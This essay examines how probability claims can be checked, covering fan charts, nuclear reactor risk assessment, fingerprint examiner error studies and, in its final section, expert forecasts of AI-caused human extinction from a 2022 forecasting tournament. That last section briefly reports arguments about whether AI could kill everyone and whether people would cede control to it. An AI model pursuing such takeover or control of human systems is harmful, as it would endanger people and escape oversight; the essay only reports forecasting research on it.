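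One of Bernanke's twelve recommendations may make the Bank of England's forecasts harder to check. Since the 1990s the Bank had published fan charts, which surround a forecast with shaded bands to show how likely different outcomes are. Bernanke thought the charts had weak foundations and that the public paid them little attention, so he advised replacing them with alternative scenarios. Scenarios may well explain the Bank's thinking better, but a scenario in which energy prices double can be checked only if prices do double. The outer band of a fan chart is meant to contain 90 percent of outcomes, and after some years anyone can count how many it did contain.

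## Nuclear reactor risk: probabilities for accidents too rare to count

Engineers who estimate the chance of a reactor's core melting have almost no past cases to count, whereas anyone can eventually count how often inflation fell inside a fan chart. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because its radioactive atoms go on decaying. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and may release radioactive material. This has happened at only a few power stations, yet regulators rely on estimates such as one severe accident in 100,000 years of a reactor's operation.

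Engineers get such figures from probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of a rare accident by combining the failure rates of parts and people. (AI developers' safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, draw on the same tradition.)

### How small probabilities multiply

An event tree starts with a fault and traces each sequence of events that could follow. Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe leaks about once every 100 years. An emergency pump should then replace the lost water, and if it fails, a second pump should take over. Each pump fails to start one time in 100, and the core melts only if both fail.

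| After a leak | Chance per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First pump works | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 | Safe |
| First pump fails, second works | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000099 | Safe |
| Both pumps fail | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 | Core melts |

The estimated rate is one core melt in a million years. The chance that each pump fails comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. The first pump won't start if its motor is broken, its power supply is dead or a technician has left its valve shut. If the chances of these are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 percent, the pump has about a 1 percent chance of not starting. Motors and valves fail often enough for engineers to keep records, which they can use to estimate the probability of an accident that nobody has ever seen.

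The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a fire in shared cables. Both pumps then fail from a shared cause after one leak in 1,000, and from separate causes after about one leak in 12,000. The core melts once in about 93,000 years, eleven times as often as it would with independent failures, although each pump is as reliable as before.

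In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to insulation while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire spread along the cables and disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment. The operators kept the core covered with water by improvising with other pumps. Analysts building an event tree would probably not have counted on that improvisation.

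### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had wanted for years to put a number on the chance of a major reactor accident. Its 1957 study estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people, but conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" exactly how unlikely that was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes later attempts to estimate the probability. In the 1960s, one contractor estimated that a major accident could happen as often as once in 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Another method gave between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The reactor manufacturer General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the commission, called that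 "nonsense", and other experts' estimates ranged from one in 100 to one in 10,000.

In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to make a proper study of reactor risk. Some of its leaders hoped that his work would supersede the 1957 study. In May 1973, before he had done much of the fault-tree work, he gave them a rough estimate of one in a million per year for a core melt with serious effects on health. When he and his team had finished that work, they estimated one core melt in 17,000 reactor-years and found that the main causes were small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause. Experts had mostly worried about the sudden rupture of a large pipe or of the reactor vessel. The results contradicted what Rasmussen had expected and what his sponsors wanted to hear, which is a point in the method's favour.

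The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had replaced the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator, published the final report in October 1975. The *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, puts the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors that the country expected to have by about 1980. The team put the uncertainty at a factor of five either way, which gives a range from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000 per reactor per year. They acknowledged that they could not prove that they had thought of every possible accident.

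Most people read only the executive summary, which compared reactors with other dangers. According to the summary, an accident killing 1,000 or more people at any of the 100 reactors was about as likely as a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American town, at one in a million per year. This was easy to misunderstand. The presenter of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion in January 1979, applied the meteor comparison to any "serious nuclear accident" when introducing the study. The study had estimated that a core melt was 5,000 times as likely as the accident in the comparison. The comparison also counted only people who died soon after the accident. Elsewhere, the summary estimated that a one-in-a-million accident would cause 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades.

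### The review, and Three Mile Island

Scientists' complaints reached Congressman Morris Udall, who wrote to the regulator, and the regulator then set up a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method and called the study a conscientious and honest effort. But they could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, and were certain the team had greatly understated the uncertainty.

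Lewis and colleagues' best example concerns control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when operators push them into the core. Rasmussen's team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts, so if the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion. If one rod failure in 100 causes the other two to fail, all three fail once in a million. The team didn't know which was right, so they multiplied the two figures and took the square root, getting one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The ordinary average of the two figures is one in two million, 500 times higher.

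Other experts were more confident than the review group, some that the estimates were too high and others that they were too low. The regulator's own staff had thought the 1974 draft generally too pessimistic about accident probabilities, according to a review published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on critiques by the electricity industry's research institute, concludes that the average estimate was most likely 12 times too high. Henry Kendall, a physicist and co-founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which was critical of the industry, told the television audience that the low numbers were "technically bankrupt". No commercial reactor core had melted by then, so there was no observed accident rate to settle the argument.

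In January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. In its policy statement, it also said that it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable, though it supported wider use of the method. Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, told the staff that they could rank accidents by importance and compare designs, but should not estimate the absolute chance of a subsystem failing unless they had adequate data. Lewis answered "That's exactly right" when asked on television whether the findings might be right even though there was no way to measure whether they were.

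Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained away. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held in most of the radioactive material. Rasmussen's team had warned about this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says that risk assessment had been dead for two months when the accident revived it.

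The accident at Three Mile Island supported the team's ranking of the dangers more than its estimate of how often a core would melt. The regulator's staff had counted 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience with reactors of this general type. At the team's estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing one in that time is about 3 percent. At one in 4,000, the top of the team's range, it is about 15 percent. The accident was therefore some evidence that the true rate was higher than the team's estimate, but one accident is too few to determine how much higher.

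### How many accident-free years a claim needs

Suppose that reactors have run for *n* reactor-years without a core melt, and that the true rate is *r* melts per reactor-year. The chance of seeing no melts in that time is about e^(−*rn*), which is about 5 percent when *rn* equals 3. If the rate were higher than 3/*n*, this result would have been less than 5 percent likely, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 percent upper limit.

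By 1975, commercial reactors of the type Rasmussen studied had run for a combined 200 years or so without a core melt. Experience alone supported only a claim that the rate was below 3/200, or about one in 67 per reactor-year. Rasmussen's estimate of one in 20,000 was 300 times lower, and all of that difference came from the calculation. Frank von Hippel, a physicist in the review group, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the rate was far below the limit set by experience.

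The table shows how long a clean record it would take to support some published figures. The last column assumes about 415 running reactors, the number the German safety organisation GRS gives. The last row is a figure the French manufacturer Areva gave a British regulator for a new reactor.

| Claimed rate per reactor-year | Accident-free reactor-years needed | Time needed with 415 reactors |
|---|---|---|
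| 1 in 4,000 | 12,000 | 29 years |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 145 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 720 years |
| 1 in 1.6 million | 4.8 million | 11,600 years |

The world's civil reactors have run for around 20,000 reactor-years in total, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*. Reactors still in operation account for about 13,600 of those, based on the ages in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Age Distribution* table. Even with no accidents, 20,000 reactor-years could not support an estimated accident probability lower than about one in 6,700 per reactor-year.

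Cores melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. That is five reactors, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. The same tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so it is fairer to count them as one accident, which gives three accidents in total, or one per 6,700 reactor-years or so. Including smaller fuel melts, such as those at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, would raise the count.

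If the true rate had been one accident in 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more in 20,000 years would have been about one in 900. At Rasmussen's figure of one in 20,000, the chance would have been about 8 percent, so the record doesn't rule his figure out, although his team studied only American designs and Chernobyl's was very different. With only three accidents, the 95 percent range for the average rate runs from about one in 32,000 reactor-years to one in 2,300.

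### How the assessments survived Fukushima

In *Disowning Fukushima* (2013), the sociologist John Downer asks why this record has done so little damage to the experts' credibility. He notes that before 2011 people commonly cited a figure of one severe accident in 100,000 years. After the disaster, Germany and Japan turned away from nuclear power, but the number of reactors proposed, planned or under construction worldwide rose from 547 to 558 by early 2012. Downer identifies four arguments that defenders of the assessments used.

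- The assessment didn't fail. Engineers design a plant to withstand hazards up to a stated size, and the tsunami was larger than the one they had assumed. The American Nuclear Society said that the outcome could be considered a "success" given the scale of the disaster.
- The failure isn't relevant elsewhere. Fukushima was an old design under weak Japanese regulators, so its assessment reveals little about other countries' reactors.
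- People broke the rules. The calculation was sound for a properly run plant, and the operator had hidden safety problems for years.
- The experts have fixed the mistake. They know about the error now and have corrected their assessments.

Downer accepts that each argument contains some truth. A tsunami is no threat to a reactor far inland, and engineers do learn from accidents. But people can make these arguments after almost any accident, however good or bad the risk assessments were. The claim that the plant met its design limits also changes what the original probability meant. A probability that holds only if the sea stays below a certain height and everybody follows the rules describes an ideal plant. People living near a real plant need to know how likely it is that the sea will rise above that height or somebody will break the rules.

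The other two arguments can be partly tested. If Fukushima's faults were unique to Japan, reviews elsewhere should have found nothing similar, but Downer reports that the American regulator found its own assessments had not given enough weight to threats to emergency generators. As for the repairs, reactors have run for roughly 6,500 reactor-years since the disaster without another core melt. By the 3/*n* rule, this record supports a rate below about one core melt per 2,200 reactor-years, but does not show whether the corrected assessments are any better.

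Lewis was frank on television about the limits of these numbers, but Downer thinks engineers discuss those limits among themselves and seldom in public. His best evidence is a 2004 guide in which the American regulator advised its staff to avoid phrases such as "There are no guarantees in life", because they cause public outrage.

He also argues that nobody could verify such numbers, however honest the engineers were. One reason comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow: a very complex system has so many parts that it may contain billions of possible accidents, each with odds of a billion to one. An analyst who dismisses each one as negligible can still be wrong about the total risk. Testing can't verify the numbers either, because a test programme would need as many accident-free years as the table above requires.

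Aircraft makers claim even lower probabilities than reactor makers do and turn out to be right, which could be taken as support for the reactor estimates. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be rarer than one in a billion flying hours, and a single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years to demonstrate that. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2016) argues that this knowledge comes from experience rather than from the calculations. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, and airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft for tens of millions of hours a year, so engineers can learn from the failures of earlier models. Reactors are fewer and more varied, and they have provided far less experience of serious failure. The argument seems right about the overall probability of an accident, but less so about the parts of a reactor, which fail often.

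### What engineers can check

The engineers reply that the method has always been mainly a way to rank weaknesses and compare designs, rather than to produce a final number. Rasmussen's team found that the biggest contributor to the chance of a core melt in one of the two reactors it examined was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow only one way. Plants with the same problem had dealt with it by 1978. Engineers could see that this repair should come first without knowing the exact chance of a core melt. Comparing designs doesn't require an exact figure either, since an error that affects both designs equally will partly cancel out.

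Engineers can also test the early branches of an event tree against experience. Suppose all 415 reactors in the world have the two emergency pumps described above and test both every month, for a total of about 5,000 joint tests a year. If the pumps are independent, both will fail the same test about once every two years. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, this will happen about five times a year. Within a few years, even if no leak occurred, engineers could tell whether a plant's risk was one in a million or eleven times higher.

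The review group cited a case in which workers testing an American-designed reactor in Germany found that its emergency shutdown system would not have worked. The regulator's staff counted that as one failure in 659 reactor-years. Since plants tested the system monthly, a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average. The staff's figures imply that the system would fail about once in every 17,000 times a plant needed it, four to five times the rate in Rasmussen's study. This estimate, based on one near miss, was better than the study's square-root calculation.

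Lewis wanted the United States to study minor reactor incidents the way it studies aircraft accidents, through an agency separate from the regulator. Since 1979 the regulator's own staff have done a version of this. They enter what went wrong in a serious incident into a model of the plant and calculate how likely the incident was to end in core damage. The calculation starts from a real event but still depends on the model for the steps that didn't happen.

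Near misses help only if the right people hear about them. In September 1977, a valve like the one that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and they found the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the builder of both reactors urged the company to warn other plants, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

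Records can also show that an assessment has used the wrong inputs. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that risk assessments assume workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows, and anyone with the incident reports can check this. Engineers' judgments are harder to defend without such records. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that racecourse odds match the results remarkably well, though they are people's opinions. But bettors see the result of every race, and the group warned that estimates could be badly wrong where no experience existed, as with the rupture of a reactor vessel.

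The largest gap in the tests is that they leave out abnormal conditions. A monthly pump test is run with the power on and the floor dry, so it cannot reveal that one wave would flood every generator. This weakens the claim that rankings can be trusted even when the absolute numbers cannot. If analysts leave a large enough tsunami out of an assessment, a higher sea wall will rank near the bottom of their list of improvements. Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced by the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

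## Fingerprint comparison: error rates measured with known answers

Researchers can test fingerprint examiners by collecting a few hundred prints and recording whose they are. Reactor risk assessments are much harder to test, because nobody can cause hundreds of meltdowns to check them. Even so, examiners gave evidence in court for about a century before anyone tested a large number of them against known answers. The tests followed an embarrassing mistake by the FBI and growing criticism from scientists.

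### What an examiner decides

A latent print is the mark a finger leaves by accident on something like a window or a plastic bag. It is often smudged and usually shows only part of the fingertip. An examiner compares it with an exemplar, a clear print from a known person. That person may be a suspect or someone found by a computer search that lists the 10 or 20 most similar prints in a database.

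*A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes the usual four steps:

1. Analysis: the examiner decides whether the latent print shows enough detail to use. If it doesn't, it is "of no value".
2. Comparison: the examiner looks at the two prints side by side, mainly at "points", the places where a ridge ends or splits.
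3. Evaluation: the examiner declares an identification (same finger), an exclusion (different fingers) or an inconclusive result.
4. Verification: a second examiner checks the conclusion.

The steps don't specify how many points must agree. FBI examiners decide for themselves when they have seen enough.

Fingerprint examiners seldom find out whether they were right. A conviction doesn't confirm a match, because the jury probably convicted partly on the examiner's evidence. A guilty plea is better evidence, but a defendant may plead guilty because the match makes the case look hopeless. After a wrong exclusion, the police may drop the suspect, and then nobody looks at the print again.

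### The Mayfield error

In March 2004 bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a print on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help. The FBI searched databases that held more than 470 million prints, and the computer listed 20 candidates. One was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner decided that the print was his, a second examiner verified the match and a unit chief agreed.

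On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish police had compared the prints and reached a negative result. Two days later its examiners said they were "absolutely confident", without finding out why the Spanish disagreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May an expert appointed by the court also concluded that the print was his. The same day, after Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud.

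The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General explained the error in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). Ten points in the print resembled points on both men's fingers, which is extremely rare. After finding those ten, the examiners began to see further details in the murky print because they expected them from Mayfield's clear one. The upper left part of the print didn't fit his finger at all, but they attributed the mismatch to a separate touch. They believed they had at least 15 matching points, more than Spain's threshold of 12, so a fixed minimum would not necessarily have prevented the mistake.

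Four experienced people agreed on the wrong answer. The second examiner knew what the first had concluded. The Inspector General's office treated the court expert's agreement as a sign that pressure from colleagues wasn't the main problem, since an outsider had no colleagues to please. But the expert, like the second examiner, started from an existing answer, which the FBI had already announced.

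The match also made other facts about Mayfield look suspicious. Investigators learned that he was a Muslim, that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute and that he had contacts with suspected terrorists. Nothing linked him to the bombing. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have rechecked the match more sceptically if it had pointed to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a character in washing-machine advertisements. In an ordinary case, a jury might have taken such facts as support for the match. The error was discovered because a second police force had the same print and kept looking for its owner.

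### The reports of 2009 and 2016

In 2009 the US National Research Council reviewed forensic science and found that many methods of comparing marks had no established error rates, and that courts were admitting evidence such as bite-mark and firearm comparisons "without any meaningful scientific validation". It accepted that there is some evidence that everyone's fingerprint ridge patterns are unique and permanent. That doesn't show that examiners are accurate. Four examiners confused Mayfield's finger with Daoud's, although the two differed, because they were working from a blurred mark.

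Seven years later PCAST, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, set out how to validate methods that depend on human judgment. It said researchers must treat the examiner as a "black box", giving many examiners many pairs of samples and counting how often their answers are wrong. PCAST concluded that experience, certification, codes of ethics and agreement among practitioners can't replace these error rates. Without them, in its view, an examiner's statement that two samples are indistinguishable is "scientifically meaningless".

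PCAST (2017) answered its critics in an addendum. The Justice Department had said that the council overlooked many suitable studies, but when asked for them, the department had none to add. A committee of fingerprint specialists compared forensic science to medicine, in which doctors often act on experience without firm evidence. The council replied that patients consent to treatment for their own benefit, while the law requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods. Several organisations said that validity could be established in other ways, but none named one. The specialists made a better point when they warned that endless black-box tests could use up the money for developing objective methods. The council agreed that such methods were now the better investment for fingerprints, because the basic tests already existed.

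### The black-box study of 2011

An FBI review committee recommended the main test in response to the Mayfield case. For *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues recruited 169 practising examiners. They built 744 pairs of prints, 520 from the same finger and 224 from different fingers, and gave each examiner about 100 of them. To make the different-finger pairs difficult, they took them from searches of an FBI database of 58 million people.

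Examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. They wrongly excluded 7.5 percent of same-finger pairs, the false negative rate. Ulery and colleagues attribute part of the difference to a culture in which examiners consider a false match the more serious error. A wrong exclusion can also do harm by clearing the person who left the print.

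About 85 percent of the examiners made at least one wrong exclusion on the test, yet 65 percent said they weren't aware of having made any since training. Knowing of past errors made no difference to how many they made on the test. Length of experience didn't predict accuracy either, as one would expect if casework rarely corrects mistakes.

The test measured the group's error rate much more precisely than any one examiner's. Each examiner saw about 33 pairs from different fingers. By the 3/*n* rule used for reactors, an examiner who got all 33 right has shown only that their false positive rate is probably below 9 percent. A court hears from one examiner, whose error rate may differ from the group's average.

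Examiners also disagreed with one another. Those who judged a same-finger pair usable were unanimous on only 48 percent of such pairs. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 of the examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1 percent of their identifications and 90.1 percent of their exclusions. Most of the changed answers became inconclusive, so few examiners switched between identification and exclusion.

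### Why a low error rate may not hold in a database search

The 0.1 percent figure is the false positive rate, the share of different-finger pairs that examiners called a match. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, mistakenly describes it as one error in every 1,000 declared matches. The share of declared matches that are wrong also depends on how many of the pairs came from the same finger. The two numbers happened to be close in the 2011 test, where 99.8 percent of declared matches were right, but they can be far apart in casework.

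In the newest black-box study, examiners identified 62.6 percent of same-finger pairs and wrongly matched 0.2 percent of different-finger pairs. The table applies these rates to three kinds of work, with an invented share of same-finger pairs for each.

| Work | Genuine pairs | False pairs | Right matches | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 suspects whom police found by other means | 500 | 500 | 313 | 1 | 0.3% |
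| 1,000 searches, top candidate only | 100 | 900 | 63 | 2 | 3% |
| 1,000 searches, all 20 candidates | 100 | 19,900 | 63 | 40 | 39% |

The examiners are equally skilled in every row. The last row is too pessimistic if candidates further down the list look less like the latent print and are easier to reject. Laboratories also have a second examiner check each match. But the table shows why a false positive rate alone doesn't determine how reliable a match is.

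A large database also supplies harder pairs. Suppose one finger in a billion resembles a certain latent print closely enough to fool an examiner. If the police compare the print with an innocent suspect's ten fingers, the chance of meeting such a lookalike is one in 100 million. If they search the 470 million prints in the FBI's databases in 2004, it is more than one in three. According to Noblis' *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022), the instructions for the newest test, the FBI's database had grown to about 1.28 billion fingers by 2021, which raises the chance to 72 percent. The computer then puts the lookalike near the top of its list, as it did with Mayfield when the real source was not in the database.

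Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in the newest study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, by giving 156 examiners pairs of prints from searches of the enlarged database. The examiners wrongly matched 0.2 percent of the different-finger pairs, and the researchers found no evidence that this rate had risen since the first study. One examiner made most of the false matches, so adding or removing a single participant could have changed the rate a great deal.

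Other studies found much higher error rates. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, report that false positive rates have exceeded 15 percent under some conditions, and that experts make more errors on close non-matches, which are very similar prints from different people. Both the low and high figures can be correct, because the rate depends on which pairs the researchers choose. Nobody knows how often real casework produces a pair as close as Mayfield's.

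A second examiner should catch most false matches, and in both large studies no two examiners made the same false match. If two examiners erred independently at a rate of 0.2 percent, both would wrongly match the same pair only once in 250,000 comparisons. But examiners' errors, like failures of the two emergency pumps in a reactor, are not always independent. An extraordinary resemblance can mislead both examiners, as it misled four in 2004.

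### Volunteers, test conditions and "inconclusive"

Most of the examiners in the 2011 study were volunteers, who may be better or more careful than examiners in general. Ulery and colleagues explained that they couldn't draw a random sample because no list of American examiners exists. About 83 percent of the participants were certified, and half had at least ten years' experience. Certified examiners reached firm conclusions more often than the others, with no significant change in accuracy. This makes it less likely that the participants' formal qualifications made the results look better, but careless examiners may still have stayed away.

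The participants also knew that it was a test. Quigley-McBride and Blackall cite evidence that examiners may be slower to declare a match when they know someone is checking, and note that test prints tend to be clearer than those from crime scenes. The tests also left out case information that could bias an examiner. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* warns that little is known about how much evidence examiners require in real cases, and that an examiner who requires less because a suspect seems guilty puts innocent people at greater risk. The tests also left out verification, which would have removed some errors. These differences distort the measured error rates in opposite directions, and nobody can say which effect is larger without testing examiners who don't know they are being tested.

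Scoring "inconclusive" answers is harder because it partly depends on what counts as a mistake. Researchers know whether two test prints came from the same finger, but they have no known answer for whether a smudge contained enough detail to decide. Ulery and colleagues count an answer as an error only if it contradicts the known source. Some critics reply that this lets an examiner avoid every error by answering "inconclusive" on every hard pair. The choice of scoring rule makes a large difference to the 2025 results.

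| Way of scoring | Error rate, different-finger pairs | Error rate, same-finger pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all answers | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Wrong answers as a share of firm conclusions | 0.3% | 6.3% |
| "Inconclusive" counted as wrong, "no value" left out | 15.8% | 25.7% |

The last row is too harsh, since "inconclusive" is sometimes the only honest answer. But the first row can make a timid examiner look accurate. In the 2011 study, individual examiners reached a firm conclusion on between 15 and 64 percent of same-finger pairs. In 23 percent of all decisions on same-finger pairs, the examiner didn't make an identification that at least one other examiner had correctly made. For a defendant facing a declared match, the middle row is probably the most useful, because it leaves out the pairs on which examiners reached no firm conclusion.

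PCAST also left out the inconclusive answers and gave the top of the statistical range instead of the best estimate. As the Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics* recounts, it therefore said that false matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306 in the FBI's study, or 1 in 18 in another crime laboratory's. The best estimate from the FBI's data is about half the 1 in 306 rate. PCAST's figures are cautious, but still far from the zero error rate that many examiners used to claim.

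*Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* examines a similar problem caused by missing answers. To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that participants in the newest study could not skip a pair, but some never finished. The researchers received 14,224 answers, about 9 percent fewer than they had assigned. If participants tended to give up when the pairs got hard, the published error rates are too low.

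Test design has distorted measured error rates much more in other forensic fields. In some firearms studies, the gun that fired each bullet was always among the choices, so examiners could work by elimination. PCAST found that such studies had understated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by a factor of more than 100.

### Bite marks

Bite-mark analysts compare an injury on a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth. Like fingerprint examiners before 2011, they had training, experience and the trust of the courts. Studies from 2009 and 2010 found that their procedures could not reliably include or exclude a suspect, and the Federalist Society quotes PCAST's finding that examiners "cannot even consistently agree" on whether an injury is a human bite. PCAST asked practitioners for any study that supported the method and received none. NAAG, the association of American state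 attorneys general, reports PCAST's view that bite-mark analysis was unlikely ever to pass such tests.

Hair comparison had an unusually direct check, because DNA testing could later show whether a hair came from the person the examiner had named. In 2002 the FBI reviewed its own cases and found that 11 percent of the hairs its examiners had matched under the microscope came from someone else. PCAST also describes a review of old trial testimony, which found that FBI hair examiners had made scientifically invalid statements in more than 95 percent of the cases where their evidence was used against a defendant.

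Fingerprint examiners therefore benefited from taking a test they could have failed. Before 2011, a judge who looked only at credentials and confidence would have had trouble telling fingerprint examiners from bite-mark analysts.

### Laboratories and courts in 2025 and 2026

After the Mayfield case, the FBI began requiring examiners to finish and record their analysis of a latent print before seeing any exemplar, so that the clearer print wouldn't influence which details they saw in the latent one. It also planned blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's answer. The plan included decoy pairs that don't match, so that a request for verification would no longer reveal that an examiner had declared a match.

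Blind testing goes further, because examiners don't know that the case is a test. Ulery and colleagues called this the ideal design but thought it might be infeasible for agencies that mostly handle physical evidence. Houston's crime laboratory has done it. CSAFE (2025), a research centre for forensic statistics, describes how the laboratory's quality staff submitted 376 prints in 144 invented cases over two years. Examiners decided whether each print was good enough to search, ran it through the database and judged whether any candidate was similar enough to report. The quality staff then marked the answers. Researchers also used software to score the prints' image quality from 0 to 100, which could help a laboratory decide which prints need extra checking.

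A programme of this size can catch a poor procedure or a careless examiner, but it can't confirm a very low error rate. Even if examiners made no false matches on 376 prints, the 3/*n* rule would show only that the rate was probably below 1 in 125. Supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 prints with no false matches.

The disagreement in 2025 was over what the tests had established. PCAST had accepted fingerprint comparison as valid, provided that examiners tell courts about its error rates. Quigley-McBride and Blackall think this was premature, although they accept that examiners can be very accurate. They object that the four steps leave so much open that each examiner in a study may be using a different method, so the error rate doesn't describe any particular method. They compare fingerprints with eyewitness identification, where about a third of real witnesses pick someone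 the police know to be innocent, but decades of experiments support particular ways of running a line-up. This is a fair criticism of the research, though a court deciding whether to believe a match has more reason to care about the error rate than about the number of studies on procedure.

Courts have been slower to act on the failures. Charles McCrory went to prison in 1985 for murdering his wife, on bite-mark evidence. *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife's Murder* (Segura and Smith, 2026) reported in October that a judge had rejected that evidence and thrown out his conviction after 41 years, but that prosecutors were still trying to keep him in prison. In June the Louisiana Supreme Court upheld a ruling that cleared Jimmie Duncan, who had spent 27 years on death row after a trial that also featured bite-mark evidence. According to *Jimmie Duncan Deserves His Life Back*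 (Kissinger, 2026), published in September, he could still face another trial.

Canadian courts have a similar problem with other techniques. *Some common forensics techniques aren't as reliable as courts presume* (Loriggio, 2026) describes research by the law professor Sara Gordon on how judges there treat sniffer dogs, ballistics and bloodstain patterns. She found all three less reliable than many people presume.

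## AI catastrophe: the probabilities experts give

Researchers can test fingerprint examiners on prints whose source is known, but they can't test estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity in the same way. It has never happened, and if it did, nobody would be left to check the forecasts. People still give estimates. In September 2026 Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic had put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38 percent by 2100.

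Expert probabilities of AI catastrophe are usually called estimates of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some cover only extinction, and others cover any disaster that costs $100 billion.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The most elaborate attempt to collect these probabilities is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers made their own forecasts, then argued in teams and wrote out their reasons.

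The organisers could not score a forecast for 2100 against the outcome. A few months earlier, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had warned that the subject offers only "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies". For distant questions, the organisers therefore paid participants for predicting others' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also paid for persuasive explanations.

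The table gives the median forecasts for 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and later summaries. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% (AI experts only) | 0.38% |
| Anything causes human extinction | 6% | 1% |
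| Anything causes a catastrophe | 20% | 9% |

The AI experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the probability of extinction from AI at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less, which is below the superforecasters' median.

In the teams' written arguments, sceptics mostly doubted that AI could kill everyone even if it tried, pointing to islands, deserts and isolated tribes. They also expected governments to keep AI away from critical systems. Participants with higher estimates thought people would hand control to AI because doing so would be much more efficient. Nobody had data that could settle whether AI could kill everyone or whether people would give it control.

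Few participants changed their minds in four months of discussion, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views "as the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback receded". As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This group also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

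### Surveys of AI researchers

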